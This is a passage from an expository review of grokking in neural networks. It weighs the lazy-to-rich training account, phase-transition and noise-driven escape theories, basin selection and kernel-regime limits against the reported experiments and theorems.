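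The proof for the late stage uses an averaging argument. In regression, by time (log s)/λ the squared error is of order λ² and the weight norm is of order 1, so the training objective, including the weight penalty, is of order λ. Gradient flow never increases the objective, which falls at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient. Because the objective can't become negative, its total decrease over the next c(log s)/λ units of time is at most of order λ. The squared gradient length must therefore be at most of order λ²/(c log s) at some moment in that interval, which makes the gradient small compared with the weight decay term, λ‖w‖. At that moment the gradient of the data loss nearly cancels the weight decay term, so the weights nearly satisfy the condition for a stationary point, where to first order no small change to the weights both preserves the fit and reduces the norm. The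 argument shows only that such a moment exists, so the theorem does not guarantee that the network stays near the stationary point afterwards.

The same analysis explains why the weight norm matters. In a homogeneous classifier, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant changes no predicted label, so the same classifier can be found at every norm. Lyu and colleagues raise this as a puzzle for the idea that networks generalize only when their norm lies in a favored range. In their theorems, the norm instead determines how far the weights have to turn to fit the data.

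### How narrow the window is

For s = 100 and λ = 0.001, log s is 4.605, so the formula puts the switch near time 4,605. Doubling s adds (log 2)/λ, or about 693, and halving λ doubles the switch time to about 9,210. The switch time varies smoothly with both settings, and there is no critical value of s at which grokking begins. The theorems are therefore consistent with the smooth dependence on output scale that Kumar and colleagues found, since a network can switch abruptly during training even if the time of the switch varies smoothly from one run to another.

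The switch is sharp in the sense that, for large enough s, the window from (1 − c)(log s)/λ to (1 + c)(log s)/λ can be as narrow as one likes relative to the delay. Hu illustrates this with factors of 0.999 and 1.001. The change is still continuous at any finite s, because the weights follow a smooth differential equation. The limit also does not involve a growing number of weights, so the switch is not a phase transition in the physical sense.

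The two-weight example shows how slowly the window narrows. After the fit, u² − v² stays close to 1 and uv = s²e^(−2λt). The fraction of the total squared weight that contributes to the output is therefore

(u² − v²)/(u² + v²) ≈ 1/√(1 + 4s⁴e^(−4λt)).

It is near 0 while two large weights almost cancel and near 1 once v has vanished. Since s and t enter only through s·e^(−λt), a larger s moves the curve to the right without changing its shape. The climb from 10% to 90% takes about 1.51/λ for any large s, so only the delay grows. For λ = 0.001:

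| s | Delay, (log s)/λ | Time from 10% to 90% | Share of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,605 | 1,511 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 9,210 | 1,511 | 16% |
| 10¹⁰ | 23,026 | 1,511 | 7% |

For the window to be 1% of the delay, s would have to be about 10⁶⁶. At any realistic scale, the switch in this model takes up a substantial part of the run. Grokking plots usually have a logarithmic time axis, so the switch would still look like a step. With s = 100, the climb runs from about 3,800 to 5,300, which is less than 4% of the width of a logarithmic axis from 1 to 10,000.

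Test accuracy can also rise more steeply than the features change, because each test example counts as correct only once it crosses a threshold. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* points out that if many examples cross it at a similar feature strength, smooth growth in the features produces a jump in accuracy. A steep accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence for the sharpness that the theorems describe.

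### A sparse rule in 100,000 dimensions

To get from these theorems to grokking, one needs a task on which the early solution generalizes badly and the late one generalizes well. Lyu and colleagues constructed one with a diagonal linear network, which is the two-weight model repeated for each of d input coordinates:

f(x) = Σₖ (uₖ² − vₖ²)xₖ.

The output is always linear in the input, with effective weights aₖ = uₖ² − vₖ². If all the uₖ and vₖ start at s, the fixed features are the input coordinates and their negatives. The kernel solution is then the linear classifier with the largest margin for a given L2 norm of the effective weights, and it tends to spread its weight over many coordinates.

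Weight decay penalizes uₖ² + vₖ². For a given effective weight aₖ, this sum is smallest when either uₖ or vₖ is zero, where it equals |aₖ|. The late problem therefore amounts to maximizing the margin for a given L1 norm, Σ|aₖ|, and its solution tends to put most of its weight on a few coordinates. The NTK does adapt in this phase, and comes to depend mostly on the relevant coordinates as the uₖ and vₖ of the irrelevant ones shrink.

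In the experiment, each input was a list of d = 100,000 random signs, and the label was the sign of a sum of just three of them, each weighted +1 or −1. The training set had n = 256 examples. For a rule with k nonzero weights, standard bounds say that the L2 solution needs on the order of kd examples, or 300,000 here, while the L1 solution needs on the order of k² log d, or about 100. These are upper bounds with their constants omitted, so they suggest a gap but don't prove that the L2 solution fails at 256 examples. It did fail in this run. The network quickly fitted the training set without generalizing, and much later its test accuracy rose sharply to 100%.

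This experiment tests which solutions appear, but not the formula for the delay, (log s)/λ. The 200,000 initial weights had a total norm of 128, so each was only about 0.29. The logarithm of 0.29 is negative, so the formula doesn't give a meaningful time. Training was lazy here mainly because there were so many coordinates. With 100,000 effective weights fitting 256 labels, each had to change very little.

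### Misgrokking

If the late solution generalizes only because it suits the task, then on a task that suits the early solution instead, the network should generalize early and fail later. Lyu and colleagues tested this with the same kind of network. They drew a random direction, labeled Gaussian inputs by which side of the perpendicular boundary they fell on, and moved the two classes apart along that direction to leave a gap of width 25. They trained the network on 32 examples.

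A random direction spreads over all the coordinates, and the wide gap between the classes makes it easy for a classifier that maximizes the L2 margin to find. A classifier that maximizes the L1 margin concentrates on a few coordinates and can miss most of the direction. As predicted, the network soon reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data. After much more training, its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the level of random guessing, which Lyu and colleagues call misgrokking.

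Misgrokking supports this account more strongly than another example of grokking would, because many theories predict that long training with weight decay helps. A theory in which smaller weights always generalize better can't explain why a network would stop generalizing under weight decay. Misgrokking also shows that feature learning doesn't always improve generalization. In both experiments, the network leaves the kernel regime and finds a solution that depends on fewer coordinates, but that solution generalizes better on only one of the tasks.

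### Completing a multiplication table

Grokking comes closest to being fully proved in matrix completion, where a network fills in the missing entries of a table. The network takes a position (i, j) as input and outputs the entry at that position in W = UUᵀ − VVᵀ, where U and V are d × d matrices that both start at s times the identity matrix.

Near the start, separate weights control each entry of W together with its mirror image across the diagonal. Fitting the observed entries doesn't affect the others, and the smallest movement that fits the data leaves those at zero. Late in training, weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared entries of U and V. Its smallest value for a given W is the nuclear norm, the sum of W's singular values, and a penalty on that norm favors matrices of low rank. A multiplication table has rank 1, because every row is a multiple of one row. The poster by Lyu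 and colleagues gives a small example:

| Observed | Early solution | Late solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ? 3 | 1 0 3 | 1 2 3 |
| ? ? 6 | 0 0 6 | 2 4 6 |
| 3 6 ? | 3 6 0 | 3 6 9 |

Lyu and colleagues used a table with d = 97 and entries scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and trained on a random 5% of the entries, about 470. With s = 10, a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the network minimized its training loss in about 10 steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million.

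The formula gives (log 10)/0.0001 ≈ 23,026 units of time, or about 230,000 steps at this learning rate. The observed delay is roughly four times as long. This doesn't refute the theorem, which fixes the ratio of observed to predicted delay only as s goes to infinity. Weight decay takes 1/(0.1 × 0.0001) = 100,000 steps to shrink the weights by a factor of e, and the theorem leaves out any fixed number of these periods because log s eventually becomes much larger. But here log s is only 2.3, and the observed delay exceeds the prediction by nearly eight periods. At this scale the formula gives the order of magnitude of the delay at best.

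Lyu and colleagues proved the early failure for this model by showing that, in the limit of large s, the unobserved entries stay at zero up to time (1 − c)(log s)/λ. They also proved that gradient flow from a slightly randomized start eventually reaches a global minimum and approximately recovers the matrix, but they did not bound how long this takes. The second proof also requires on the order of d(log d)² observed entries, which is about 2,000 for d = 97 before constants, so it probably doesn't cover a run with 470.

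### The same delay with fixed features

Larger experiments support the dependence on λ. A time of (log s)/λ in the gradient flow corresponds to (log s)/(ηλ) training steps at learning rate η. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* reports a test on addition modulo 23 with an 84 × 90 grid of learning rates and weight decays. Among the networks that generalized, the number of steps until test accuracy first reached 10% was proportional to 1/(ηλ). The time to reach 80% scaled the same way in a smaller grid of one-block transformers, even though transformers aren't homogeneous.

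A delay of this form doesn't show that a network has learned features, as the same paper warns. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that ridge regression, a linear model with fixed features and weight decay of strength λ, can grok with a delay that grows as 1/λ and as the logarithm of the initialization scale. The training data quickly determine some combinations of the weights, but only weight decay acts on the others, and any large random values in these spoil the test predictions until they decay. The timing law is therefore evidence that weight decay controls the length of the delay. Showing a change from kernel behaviour to feature learning requires comparing the functions that the network computes before and after, which is possible for the diagonal network and the multiplication table.

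That timescale can be long in ordinary training too. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) notes that with decoupled weight decay, a common variant that shrinks the weights in a separate step, the weights average their recent updates over about 1/(ηλ) steps. The best averaging time tends to be a fixed number of passes through the data, so the weights can keep relaxing for much of a training run.

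### What the theorems leave out

The late theorem concerns stationary points, which need not be the best solutions. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) explains that maximizing the margin of a homogeneous network is in general a non-convex problem, and that the conditions for a stationary point are only local. A network could satisfy them with a much smaller margin than the best available, and nothing would then guarantee that it generalizes. In the diagonal network, for example, Lyu and colleagues expect that the step from a stationary point to the L1 solution can be proved, but they did not prove it.

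Xu and colleagues conclude that the result does not provably imply grokking. They are right, since neither theorem covers test error. The theorem for early training identifies the function the network computes, so one can work out its test error for a given task. The theorem for late training only narrows down the possible functions. The theorems therefore strongly support a long stay in the kernel regime, but give weaker support for what follows.

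The theorems also require smooth networks, which excludes rectified linear units, although Lyu and colleagues expect the proof to extend to them. Homogeneity is a more serious restriction, because *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* lists biases, normalization layers, some residual connections and standard attention among the things that generally break it. The transformers in which Power and colleagues discovered grokking therefore fall outside the theory. The zero initial output also matters. When Lyu and colleagues varied s on modular addition, they obtained it by setting the initial readout to zero.

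Weight decay must be small but nonzero. In their modular-addition runs, raising λ made the network generalize earlier, until the penalty became so strong that training accuracy eventually collapsed. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives a similar limit in a simpler model, where too much weight decay prevents the network from reaching the target accuracy.

### Without weight decay

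A classifier can approach the same kind of late solution without weight decay. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (2025) reviews earlier results showing that once gradient flow has classified every training example correctly, the weight norm grows without bound and the direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of the margin problem. But the direction changes extremely slowly, because confidently classified examples produce tiny gradients. Even for linear logistic regression, the distance to the maximum-margin solution shrinks only as (log log t)/(log t).

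In an appendix, Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular addition without weight decay (λ = 0), raising the learning rate in proportion to 1/loss to reach very large values of t. The network fitted its training set early, but its test accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% only as t went from 10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The logarithm of t grew a hundredfold during this rise, so the change was gradual even on a logarithmic axis. With weight decay, the same kind of network made the jump in test accuracy at around 10⁷ steps.

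The sharpness therefore comes from weight decay, which shrinks ρ at a steady exponential rate, so ρ passes 1 in a time that doesn't depend on s. Other slow forces can end the kernel regime, but less abruptly. For example, when label noise makes a diagonal network drift along its zero-loss solutions, the switch is sharp only on a logarithmic time scale.

Networks without weight decay can still grok within a reasonable time if they start out less lazy, because their features begin to change while some training error remains. Kumar and colleagues found a gradual transition in networks of this kind, whereas Lyu and colleagues proved a sharp one for networks that fit their data almost completely before their features begin to change.

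## The case for a phase transition in the physical sense

A phase transition in the physical sense becomes sharp only as the system itself grows, unlike the switch near time (log s)/λ. The most developed theory of such a transition models a network's hidden units, or neurons, somewhat like molecules and predicts which state they settle into when noise perturbs the weights during training. The theory gives good reason to expect a sharp transition in noise, data size and width, but it is much less clear whether that transition explains the delay in grokking.

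### Competing minima

Take a system of size d and describe its state by an order parameter Φ. In many systems, the probability of each value has the form

p(Φ) ∝ e^(−d·S(Φ)),

where the function S does not depend on d. It plays the role of a free energy, which is low where the energy is low or where many microscopic arrangements share the same Φ. A large system spends almost all its time near the lowest minimum of S.

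If S has two minima, A and B, and B is higher by 0.02, the odds of finding the system at B are roughly e^(−0.02d), which is about 1 in 20 for d = 150 and 1 in 10¹³ for d = 1,500. If a control parameter then smoothly lowers B below A, the odds reverse over a range of the parameter that shrinks as 1/d. In the limit of infinite d, the system therefore jumps from A to B, which is a first-order transition. In a continuous transition, the occupied minimum moves and Φ changes without a jump.

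A first-order transition can also stop halfway. When a piston compresses water vapour, droplets start to form at a certain volume. If all the vapour condensed at once, the pressure would drop and liquid would no longer be favourable. Instead, just enough vapour condenses to keep the two minima equally deep, and the share of liquid grows as the piston moves further. Vapour and droplets coexist in this mixed phase.

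### Neurons that align with a teacher

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, applied this picture to networks trained with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with weight decay and random noise at every step. The weights keep moving, but they eventually reach an equilibrium in which the probability of each configuration is constant and proportional to e^(−E/T). Here E is the training loss plus the weight penalty, and the temperature T measures the strength of the noise. Rubin and colleagues set the temperature through a noise variance σ² and fixed how widely the weights would spread without data, so lowering σ² gives the data more influence, much as adding examples does.

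In their first model, a fixed "teacher" function generates the labels. Each input x is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and the label is

y = t + ε(t³ − 3t), with t = w\*·x and ε = −0.3,

where w\* is a hidden direction of length 1. The network adds up the outputs of N neurons, each applying an S-shaped function to w·x, and both layers train. The order parameter belongs to a single neuron: Φ = w·w\*, the overlap between its weights and the teacher's.

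When N, d and the number of examples n grow together at suitable rates, the neurons become statistically independent and all have the same S. With the weight spread used in the experiment, it is

S(Φ) = Φ² − (2u/π)·g·(b − 2cg)², where g = Φ²/(2 + 2Φ²).

The first term penalizes large weights. The second rewards reducing the remaining error, where b and c are the amounts of the linear and cubic parts that the network has yet to learn. The strength of this reward, u, is proportional to n²/(σ⁴dN), so it increases with more data, less noise or a narrower network. Because c is negative here, the bracket grows with Φ, so new minima can appear at a large overlap, roughly Φ = ±1, while the minimum at zero still exists.

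As neurons align with the teacher, b and c shrink, and so does the benefit of aligning more neurons. This feedback corresponds to the falling pressure in the vapour and produces a mixed phase, in which the aligned neurons correspond to the droplets.

| Phase | State of the neurons |
|---|---|
| Gaussian feature learning | All fluctuate around zero overlap, more widely along w\* than in a random network |
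| Mixed phase | Some fluctuate around zero overlap, others around the teacher's direction |
| Specialized phase | Nearly all are aligned with the teacher |

Rubin and colleagues tested the first of the two boundaries with N = 700, n = 3,000 and d = 150. They trained ensembles of 200 networks for 360,000 epochs at noise variances from 0.1 to 0.3. The theory predicts a transition at u ≈ 30.2, which corresponds to σ² ≈ 0.18 in these settings. The cubic part of the networks' output began to grow near that value, and the onset became sharper as they increased the width from one-eighth to twice the original, adjusting the other settings to match. The distribution of overlaps also approached the predicted one, including the raised probability near Φ = 1.

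This is good evidence for the predicted transition, but the noise variances tested were 0.05 apart, so it could lie anywhere between 0.15 and 0.2. With feature learning, these networks started to learn the cubic part from 3,000 examples, whereas an infinitely wide network with a fixed kernel would need about 500,000. Rubin and colleagues conjecture that the number of examples needed with feature learning grows in proportion to d instead of d³.

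### Features change before the transition

The kernel already changes before the transition. In a random network with d = 150, the overlap Φ has variance 0.5/150, or about 0.0033. Expanding S near zero shows that this variance grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ub²/π), which is about six at the transition, where solving the theory's equations gives b ≈ 0.3. By then the network has learned about 70% of the linear part of the target, compared with the 30% or so it would have learned at the same noise level with the random network's kernel held fixed.

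So by the time the jump occurs, the kernel has already changed smoothly and substantially. The jump is a second kind of feature learning, in which some neurons align with the teacher and the network starts to learn the cubic part. The result does not contradict the smooth departure from the kernel regime that Kumar and colleagues found, because the same network could go through a gradual crossover first and a sharp transition later.

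In the second model, modular addition, the order parameter is the strength of one periodic wave in a neuron's weights. When the modulus p is large, the kernel before the transition is that of a random network. It gives the same eigenvalue to (p − 1)² periodic functions, only a few of which make up the target, so kernel regression would need almost the whole addition table to learn the task.

The numbers for this model come from solving the theory's equations for p = 401 and N = 1,000, not from trained networks. As the noise variance falls, the mixed phase begins at about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. The error stays constant until the mixed phase begins and is 30% lower when it ends. Each neuron jumps between two states, but the network's error falls continuously as the share of aligned neurons grows, with a kink at each end of the mixed phase. So a first-order transition need not make test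 error drop discontinuously, even in an infinitely large network. To keep the equations solvable, Rubin and colleagues added an unusual penalty on the sixth power of the weights, though they report qualitatively similar results with a more natural one.

Later work supports a sharp onset of feature learning under noise, but not always of the same kind. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks on sparse parity, where the label is the product of a few of the inputs, each +1 or −1. The network's alignment with the target was zero up to a critical number of examples and then rose abruptly. In their theory, the unaligned state becomes unstable at that point, rather than remaining a minimum while another becomes lower. Their simplest equations predicted the onset fairly well but badly underestimated how much generalization improved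 afterwards, because they left out how neurons come to concentrate on the relevant inputs. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) proves that a related form of noisy training has a sharp transition as temperature varies, using its own definition of feature learning.

### Equilibrium has no delay

None of these equilibrium theories contains a grokking delay, because they describe networks after so much training that time no longer matters. Rubin and colleagues use "grokking" to mean a sudden improvement as the experimenter changes the data, noise or width from one run to the next.

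The theory also has no gap between training and test error. To make the equations tractable, Rubin and colleagues replace sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which becomes exact when n and σ² both go to infinity with n/σ² fixed. With infinitely many examples, the training set represents the whole distribution, so a network can't do well on it and badly elsewhere. In the modular-addition model, the training set is the full table, so there are no held-out examples.

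In an appendix, Rubin and colleagues partly fill this gap with an experiment. They trained 50 networks at each of three widths for 7 million epochs, using only 600 examples in 150 dimensions, a noise variance of 0.05 and a stronger cubic part (ε = −1.2). Reducing the width from 2,800 to 700 took the networks through the transition, and extra minima appeared in the measured distribution of overlaps. At width 700, the test loss stayed flat or rose slightly for a long time and then dropped sharply. So the transition and delayed generalization can occur in the same network, but the experiment does not show that the transition causes the delay. The theory also gives no formula for the length of the delay.

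### Waiting for noise

A first-order transition could cause a delay if the network gets stuck in the old minimum. When B first drops below A, the system is still at A and has to cross a barrier to reach B. Until it does, it is metastable. Similarly, very pure water can stay liquid well below 0 °C because small ice crystals tend to melt before they are large enough to grow.

Noise eventually carries the system over the barrier. For a barrier of height ΔE and temperature T, the average wait is

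τ ≈ τ₀e^(ΔE/T),

where τ₀ depends on the curvature of the landscape. The wait is extremely sensitive to temperature: if ΔE/T is 10, halving T makes the wait about 22,000 times longer. The escape itself is quick, so a plot of the error against time would show a long plateau and then a sudden drop.

In Rubin and colleagues' cubic model, the barrier height at the transition, estimated from S, is only about 0.01 per input dimension. For d = 150, the exponent is about 1.5, so the barrier would make a single neuron's escape take only about 4.5 times as long. For d = 3,000, the exponent is 30 and the factor is about 10¹³. This rough estimate ignores how b and c change during training, but it suggests that the barrier is too low to explain a long delay in the networks they tested and would make escape impractically slow in much larger ones.

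Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, measured escape times directly. They used a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by three weight matrices in a row. Suppose the data contain a feature of strength c, and the network has learned an amount a of it. Three equally strong layers need weights of size a^(1/3) to produce a, so the loss with weight decay is

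½(a − c)² + (3/2)λa^(2/3).

Near a = 0, the penalty a^(2/3) rises faster than the error falls. A state that ignores the feature is therefore always a local minimum, even when learning the feature would give a lower sum of error and penalty. With two layers, the penalty is λa, and the barrier between ignoring the feature and learning it disappears.

Their data had two features, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. To trap a network in the state with only the stronger feature, they first trained it with weight decay just above 0.36, the critical value at which the weaker feature becomes unlearnable, and then lowered the weight decay to 0.32. The network stayed trapped for about 5,500 epochs before abruptly learning the weaker feature. A network trapped with neither feature took more than 10,000 epochs to learn both. This dependence on earlier training settings is called hysteresis, and it is typical of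 first-order transitions.

Using only 25 training examples and λ = 0.0025 also produced a gap between training and test error. Both errors plateaued, with the test error higher, then dropped after about 1,500 epochs. Because the network is linear, it can't memorize arbitrary labels, so its training error never reached zero.

In stochastic gradient descent, each step uses a random batch of examples, and the resulting noise acts like a temperature proportional to η/B, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. The logarithm of the escape time should therefore be linear in B/η. Ersoy and Wiesner measured escape times at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, averaging over 50 runs at each. A straight line fit the results well (R² = 0.991), but they kept the batch size at 64, so they didn't test the effect of B.

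The slope of the line gives a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05, about 50 times their estimate of 0.003 for the lowest path out of the trap. They attribute the difference to the curvature of the landscape in the network's other 169 directions. This explanation doesn't work, at least with the standard escape formula they use, because curvature changes τ₀, which shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. A saddle broader than the minimum, as they suppose, would also make escape faster. The conversion from η/B to temperature is a possible source of error, because any mistake in it would change the fitted barrier by the same factor.

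The calculated barrier is also doubtful. Solving their condition for the saddle at λ = 0.32 and c = 0.8 gives a barrier of about 0.03, but under the same equations, learning the weaker feature lowers the total loss only when λ is below about 0.295. The measured escapes are real, but the theory does not yet explain how long they take.

A more basic problem is that Ersoy and Wiesner trapped the networks deliberately. At the same settings, networks that started from random weights converged in about 10 epochs. This mechanism could explain ordinary grokking only if training from a random start led into such a trap, which they did not show.

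### Grokking without noise

Grokking occurs even in training that uses the whole data set at every step and has no added noise. Noise-driven escape therefore can't explain all grokking, because without noise the delay would be infinite. In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers this way, without dropout, so that two copies starting from the same state stayed identical. The networks still generalized late. Montanari and Wang also used noiseless full-batch gradient descent in the runs where a single unit learns a hidden direction late in training. Gradient flow can't cross a barrier, because it never increases the training objective. Gradient descent with finite steps could cross a very small one, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it needed to.

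Noise can still affect the delay, which Chan and colleagues shortened by adding a large amount of random noise or by randomly exchanging about 1% of the weights within each layer. They compare memorization to a glass, a material that cooled too fast to reach its most stable arrangement and then relaxes extremely slowly. The distance that the weights moved over 20 epochs fell from about 1 at the start of training to about 0.01 around epoch 100, and to about 0.0001 by the end of the 10,000-epoch run. A network can therefore stay stuck for a long time without a barrier because it moves slowly.

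The learning rate η helps to distinguish these explanations. If weight decay λ sets the delay, the number of steps before grokking should be proportional to 1/(ηλ). If noise has to carry the network over a high barrier, the number should grow exponentially with 1/η. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) describes the plateau in transformers as metastable and reports two settings in which ηλ differs by a factor of 200. Grokking took about 3,000 steps in one and 570,000 in the other, a factor of 190. This is close to what the weight-decay explanation predicts, though the networks also differed in depth and optimizer settings.

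Training can also involve a long wait without noise if it passes near a saddle, a point where the loss curves upwards in most directions but downwards in at least one. A network near a saddle has a downhill route out but starts down it very slowly. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, in which Montanari and Wang derived a threshold of about 6.0 examples per input dimension, describes such a case in detail. It separates easy directions in the data, which gradient descent finds within a fixed number of steps, from hard ones, which it doesn't. For example, if a target depends on two hidden directions and stays the same when they are swapped, the sum of the two directions is typically easy to find and their difference is hard. In this theory too, features can therefore begin to form well before the late transition.

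After the early steps, the weights have a component of only about 1/√d along a hard direction. Above the threshold, downward curvature makes this component grow as e^(kt), where k is the strength of the curvature, so it becomes large after a time of about (log d)/(2k). If k stayed the same, increasing d from 5,000 to 5 million would less than double this time. A barrier proportional to d would instead make this time grow exponentially with d.

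This transition is sharp in an infinitely large system, but its threshold depends on how gradient descent moves and where it starts, not on the free energies of competing equilibrium states. The best known efficient algorithm can find the hidden direction from about 0.5 examples per dimension, a twelfth of what the network needs, so the data contain enough information well below the network's threshold. Starting the network from the output of such an algorithm reduced the number of examples needed about fivefold.

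*Feature Lottery?* (2026) gives a similar account of the grokking plateau. It reports that the initial state becomes unstable within about 40 steps and that the network then spends thousands of steps near a saddle. The time to escape varied by more than a factor of ten with weight decay. The paper calls the plateau metastable, but that term usually refers to a local minimum, and a network can descend from near a saddle without noise.

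### Looking for a barrier

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked for a barrier between memorizing and generalizing states in one-layer transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 67. They estimated the volume of weight space at each combination of training loss and test accuracy. The logarithm of this volume is an entropy, and a first-order transition might show up as a region of low entropy between the two kinds of state. Their sampling method pushes the network away from combinations it has already visited, so it can map states that ordinary training would rarely reach. They found no such low-entropy region, and generalizing states took up far more volume than memorizing ones at the same training loss. They concluded that grokking is not a first-order transition.

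This is strong evidence against a single large barrier in the networks Zhang and colleagues studied, but it doesn't refute the theory of Rubin and colleagues, which places the barrier in the overlap of each neuron. In the mixed phase, neurons can cross one at a time, so a measure of the whole network, such as test accuracy, could improve steadily even though each neuron has its own barrier. The two studies also used different architectures, and Zhang and colleagues confined the weights to fixed ranges, whereas Rubin and colleagues used weight decay and noise.

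*How to explain grokking* (2024) proposes an entropic obstacle with no difference in loss. On this account, noise makes the network wander among solutions with zero training loss, from narrow ravines into a wide valley where solutions generalize. A random walk needs about L² steps to cover a distance that directed motion covers in L steps. This would explain why fitting took about 1,000 steps and generalization about 1,000,000 in the best-known run by Power and colleagues. But Power and colleagues also found that removing a little data greatly lengthened the time to generalize while hardly changing the time to fit, so the L² relation can't hold in general. A random walk driven by noise also can't explain grokking in noiseless training.

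### Which basin is preferred

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, compares the regions of low loss, or basins, that a network might end up in. Around a solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within a small amount δ of the minimum shrinks roughly as δ^ℓ. The exponent ℓ, called the local learning coefficient, is small when many different changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. The free energy of a basin with loss L is then approximately

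F ≈ nL + ℓ log n,

where n is the number of examples. Of two basins that fit the data equally well, the one with the smaller ℓ has the lower free energy. If that basin has a slightly higher loss, it can still be favored while n is small. But the nL term grows faster than the log n term, so with enough data the basin with the lower loss overtakes it, which would be a first-order transition in the amount of data.

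Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, propose that grokking is a move from a memorizing basin with a large ℓ to a generalizing basin with a small ℓ. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden units on addition modulo 53 and estimated ℓ during training, using only the training data. Averaged over 100 runs, ℓ rose to a peak and then fell while validation accuracy climbed.

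Cullen and colleagues' formulas support this ranking less well than their measurements do. For p = 53 and K = 1,024 units, the memorizing solution has ℓ between p(2p − 1)/2, or about 2,783, and pK/2 = 27,136. The general formula for the generalizing solution gives K(3p − 1)/2 = 80,896, which would make it the less favored. The generalizing solution can have the lower ℓ only if the trained network behaves as though it had fewer than about 344 distinct units, and it is certain to have the lower ℓ only below about 35. Cullen and colleagues allow for this possibility, but they also found that the final ℓ grew in proportion to the width, so the number of distinct units probably grows with width too.

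Even a correct ranking would not give the length of the delay. The n in the formula is the number of examples, which stays fixed during a grokking run, and Cullen and colleagues leave the timing of the move between basins to the optimizer's dynamics.

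## The case that features are learned from the start

Kumar and colleagues made their networks lazy with a large output scale, and Lyu and colleagues proved their theorems for large initial weights. Many networks that grok, including the transformers in which Power and colleagues discovered the effect, start from ordinary weights. It is less clear that these networks are in the kernel regime before they generalize.

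Whether early feature learning contradicts the lazy-to-rich account depends partly on how one reads that account. On a strict reading, the features don't change until test performance starts to improve. On a loose reading, they change from the start, but so slowly that the network fits its training set with features close to the initial ones. Any clear feature change during the plateau refutes the strict reading. The loose reading is harder to test, because one must compare how fast the features change with how fast the network fits the training set, or check whether the network behaves like its linear approximation during the fit.

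### How much of the addition table a kernel needs

The best theoretical argument for an early kernel regime comes from modular addition. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues prove that a broad class of kernel methods can't learn addition modulo p from a small share of the addition table. The class contains every method that fixes its kernel before seeing the data and treats the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so that swapping 5 and 12 throughout the data only swaps them in the predictions. Kernel regression with the initial NTK of a standard network is one of these methods.

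The proof uses this symmetry. For such a method, learning a + b = c is on average exactly as hard as learning a table with randomly renamed inputs and answers. With n training examples and p possible answers, the kernel's predictions are weighted sums of np functions, which don't depend on the renaming. But the renamed tables, apart from their common average value, are spread evenly over a space of (p − 1)³ dimensions. On average, the np functions can therefore capture at most np/(p − 1)³ of the target's variation, roughly the share of the table used for training. For p = 113 and training on 30% of the table, the limit is about 31%.

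Mohamadi and colleagues prove that when a network trains on less than some constant fraction of the table, its expected squared error is at least half that of outputting zero everywhere. They also prove that a wide enough network can fit its training set perfectly in the kernel regime. These results explain why very different architectures could all first memorize the training entries and fail on the rest of the table.

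A network that learns features needs less data. If a two-layer network fits its training examples with a large enough margin while all its weights stay small, about p^(5/3) examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. As a share of the table's p² entries, this shrinks slowly as p grows. For p = 113, it is about 2,640 of 12,769 entries, or 21%. The experiments used twice as many.

The lower bound applies to squared error, so it doesn't rule out high accuracy. If a method's outputs were all 29% of the correct values, its squared error would be about half that of outputting zero, but the right answer would still always score highest. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that a similar limit holds for accuracy.

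A bigger gap in the argument is that the theorem applies only to networks in the kernel regime, and poor generalization doesn't show that a network is in that regime. A network whose features had adapted to its particular training examples could fail in the same way.

### Measuring the kernel during training

Mohamadi and colleagues therefore also measured the NTK. They subtracted the initial NTK matrix from the matrix at each later step and recorded the norm of the difference. In two-layer networks trained by gradient descent, the difference stayed small until the network had fitted its training set, and then grew by orders of magnitude. The same happened in one-layer transformers trained on modular addition with AdamW, an adaptive optimizer with weight decay. They caution that AdamW, unlike gradient descent, is not known to behave like a kernel method early in training.

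This is fairly good evidence that most of the change in the kernel comes late, but the plot can hide a substantial early change. For example, if the NTK starts with norm 100 and turns by 60° during the fit without growing, the features have changed drastically, but the norm of the difference is only 100. If that norm later reaches 50,000, the early change takes up 0.2% of the height of the plot.

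A kernel distance that ignores overall size avoids this problem:

1 − ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖),

where ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is zero if one kernel is a rescaled copy of the other, and 0.5 for the 60° turn. Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024), in *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*, used this distance on image classification tasks. They found that the NTK moved significantly away from its initial state well before test performance improved.

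That contradicts the strict reading, at least for the networks they trained. But the early change may not have helped with the task, since a kernel can also turn in directions that don't.

### The critical dimension

To find out whether features improve early, one needs a measure that takes the labels into account. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues split each network into an encoder φ, which turns an input into a list of internal features, and a readout matrix W, so that

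f(x) = Wφ(x).

They then track the encoder's "critical dimension", which measures how thoroughly its features separate the labels.

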